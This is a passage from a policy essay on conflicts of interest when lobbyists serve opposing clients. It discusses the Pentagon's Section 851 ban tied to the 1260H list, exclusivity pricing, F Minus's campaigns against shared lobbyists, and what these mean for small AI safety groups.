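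Notifying clients of a conflict does not help anyone else. A developer and a publisher could both consent to sharing a lobbyist, but a senator who took the lobbyist's summary as impartial would learn nothing from the notice.

### Bans, and the Pentagon's rule on Chinese clients

A ban would address conflicts that clients know about but cannot police. The D.C. rule for lawyers already forbids arguing both sides of the same matter, even with the clients' consent. Congress could extend that rule to all lobbyists. Such a ban would face a harder constitutional test than a disclosure law because it would limit whom a lobbyist may speak for, but courts might accept a narrow rule against taking both sides of one provision.

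A much broader federal restriction for one group of clients took effect on 30 June 2026. Section 851 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 bars the Pentagon from awarding a contract to any company that has a contract with a lobbyist for a company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. The ban also applies if the contractor's parent or subsidiary has hired the lobbyist.

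The prohibition can apply even if the two clients do not disagree about anything. According to the law firm alert *Contractors Should Prepare for Looming Prohibition on Contracting with Lobbyists* (2026), contractors have to ask about a lobbyist's work for listed companies even if it is unrelated to the lobbyist's work for them. The wording also appears to cover contracts for services other than lobbying. Before bidding for a Pentagon contract, TurbineOne, the defence company that hired Forbes Tate for AI messaging, would therefore need to know whether Forbes Tate lobbied for a listed company.

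The government wrote the detailed terms in a hurry. Covington's *Regulations Issued for New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants* (2026) explains that the Pentagon dropped its plan for a formal rule with public comment and instead changed its contracting regulations directly, through a "class deviation". By submitting a bid, a company now declares that it has no contract with a covered lobbyist. A contractor is protected if it made "reasonable inquiries" and concluded that its lobbyist was not covered, but neither the statute nor the deviation defines "reasonable". Covington suggests getting written certificates from lobbyists and consultants.

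Lawyers also disagree about how far the ban reaches. The deviation contains a second, broader definition of Chinese military companies. Parker Poe (2026) warns that this could require bidders to declare more, while Covington thinks that only the 1260H list matters. The Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) says on its *Section 851 Implementation* page that the ban covers renewals and extensions of existing contracts. Covington finds the statute unclear on this point, since it mentions only entering into a contract.

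The list can change too. The Pentagon revised the deviation on 16 July, after a federal court temporarily barred it from treating the Chinese technology company Alibaba as a listed company under Section 851. A lobbyist for Alibaba could therefore keep her defence clients for now, but might later have to choose between them and Alibaba.

Section 851 protects the government from a feared security risk, not clients from disloyalty. It is still a useful model because Congress put the duty on contractors, who have a strong reason to ask questions, and so did not have to regulate lobbyists directly. As ClearanceJobs points out, lobbying firms now have to choose between Chinese clients and defence contractors. There is no good record yet of how many firms have dropped clients, or which ones.

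Congress or a state could use the same method for AI, for example by refusing to buy from a developer whose lobbyist also advised the agency that regulates it. That would be easier to justify than barring developers from sharing a lobbyist with any critic, which could leave the critic without a lobbyist.

### Exclusive contracts and in-house staff

A client can also pay for an exclusive contract that bars a firm from working for named opponents or for one side of an issue. This is narrower and cheaper than barring the firm from taking any other AI client. The contract cannot erase what the firm learned in earlier work or make its lobbyists work harder.

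The price of an exclusivity promise is likely to favour large clients. Suppose a developer pays $50,000 a quarter, a safety group pays $10,000, and each has a 50% chance of hiring a given firm. If the group wants the firm to promise never to work for the developer, the firm gives up an expected $25,000 a quarter and will charge the group that much extra, raising its bill from $10,000 to $35,000. If the developer wants the opposite promise, the firm gives up only $5,000, and the developer's bill rises by just 10%. (This ignores the cost of doing the work.) Large developers could therefore cheaply keep many firms from working for their opponents, which is the danger the D.C. Court of Appeals warned about.

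In-house staff have no other clients, so they aren't tempted to hold back to protect fees from someone else. They can also supervise an outside lobbyist by checking her drafts and attending important meetings. But they have their own careers and friendships, and Kersh's research suggests that employing a lobbyist directly doesn't guarantee loyalty.

Salaries are a serious obstacle for small groups. In Strickland and Chakravadhanula's data, the average cause-based health group paid its lobbyists less than one full-time professional would cost. A new employee may also take years to build the contacts that an established firm already has.

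### F Minus and pressure to drop a lobbyist

Public campaigns against law firms are older than AI lobbying. Ralph Nader once led protests against Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering for representing General Motors in environmental litigation. Monroe Freedman, a leading defender of zealous advocacy, thought it proper to ask lawyers publicly to justify their choice of clients, but not to blame them for lawful tactics once they had accepted the work. Wendel finds this inconsistent, arguing that if the legal system's purposes excuse a lawyer's tactics, they should usually excuse her choice of client too.

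F Minus has made the most systematic attempt to apply this kind of pressure to lobbyists. In July 2023 it launched a public database built from 2022 lobbying records. According to The Washington Times (2023), the database listed 1,500 lobbyists who worked both for fossil-fuel companies and for cities, universities, environmental groups or companies with climate commitments. F Minus now puts the number at more than 1,500, all at state level. Its director, James Browning, urged anyone worried about climate change to "cut ties with these lobbyists".

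Most of these overlaps do not show that a lobbyist argued both sides of a bill. The clients include the Cincinnati Symphony Orchestra and the Florida Aquarium, which may never have asked their lobbyists to work on energy.

Some of the individual cases are much stronger:

- In Colorado, F Minus and a Brown University laboratory found firms that supported climate legislation for local governments while opposing it for fossil-fuel clients.
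- In California, two University of California campuses testified in 2023 for a bill to sell the state pension fund's fossil-fuel investments. Arc Strategies, which represented the university president's office, helped the oil driller Berry defeat it.
- In 2024, Stanford research on the dangers of gas stoves helped a bill on warning labels through the California Assembly. Stanford's own lobbying firm, Cruz Strategies, opposed the bill for a gas company, and the governor vetoed it.

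The Colorado cases are direct conflicts, and they became public in a state where lobbyists report clients' positions. The Stanford case is less clearly a conflict, because a university does not necessarily want every law that its researchers' work supports. In 2023, Burns reported a similar pattern in The Lever: lobbyists fighting a California bill on corporate carbon emissions also worked for cities and environmental groups.

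Environmental groups disagree about whether to hire lobbyists who also work for the fossil-fuel industry. The Natural Resources Defense Council told The Washington Times that as a rule it uses firms without such clients, though it sometimes hires ones that can build support in both parties. The Environmental Defense Fund does not automatically reject lobbyists with fossil-fuel clients, and said that sharing one can reveal "productive alignment in unexpected places". This is the argument that shared lobbyists can broker deals between opposing clients, but the group offered no example of such a deal.

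In 2025 F Minus turned its attention to Elon Musk, whose Department of Government Efficiency was then cutting federal spending. Streetsblog USA's *Elon Musk Is Hiring the Same Lobbying Firms* describes a report that named hundreds of organisations sharing a lobbying firm with at least one of Musk's companies, including Atlanta's transit agency, more than 40 California cities and several climate charities. Browning wanted these organisations to tell their lobbying firms to drop Musk's companies or lose their other clients. He also called for state laws requiring lobbyists to disclose conflicts to clients.

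There is little evidence that such pressure changes much. Browning told Streetsblog USA that some firms had already dropped oil companies after environmental clients complained, but the article names none of the firms. The best-documented case of a client leaving its lobbyist is still the Minneapolis health group that dropped its tobacco lobbyist. Even a successful campaign may only move an oil company to another firm, which would hurt the company very little unless the first firm had unusually good contacts.

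F Minus combines two complaints that call for different responses. A city whose lobbyist opposes the city's own bill has a complaint about loyalty, which even a firm believer in client neutrality can share. An orchestra whose lobbyist also represents oil companies is objecting to who her other clients are. The orchestra is free to drop her, but if every client left for that reason, lobbyists would avoid controversial clients. In a state whose leaders badly want AI investment, those might include AI safety groups.

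### What small AI safety groups could lose

A ban on serving adverse clients could hurt a safety group whose lobbyist also works for a developer. The firm would have to drop one of them, and it would probably drop the group, which is likely to pay less. A developer that lost its firm could easily replace it, since the largest developers already hire several.

Browning himself thinks most of the groups he wants to help need lobbyists, because legislators rely on lobbyists for expertise. In states with term limits, he says, lawmakers often have to leave just as they start to understand a subject. A safety group that refused to hire any firm with an AI developer as a client might have to rely on people those lawmakers had never met.

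Whether a group is better served by a shared lobbyist or an independent one depends partly on how much the shared lobbyist holds back. Suppose a shared lobbyist can get the group's amendment in front of a committee chair 60% of the time, and an independent one only 30%. The group does better with the shared lobbyist as long as she is more than half as persuasive as the independent one, despite her divided loyalty. Leaks could change the answer, and nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI lobbying.

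A small group can reduce the risk without giving up the firm's contacts. It could hire the well-connected firm to lobby on research funding, where the developer has no reason to object, and use its own staff or an allied group's lobbyist on preemption and liability. Its contract could name the individual lobbyists, require prompt notice of any client on the other side of a listed bill, and let the group leave immediately without penalty. These terms take little work to write, but the group would still need someone to read the bills and notice when a new draft puts two of the firm's clients on opposite sides.
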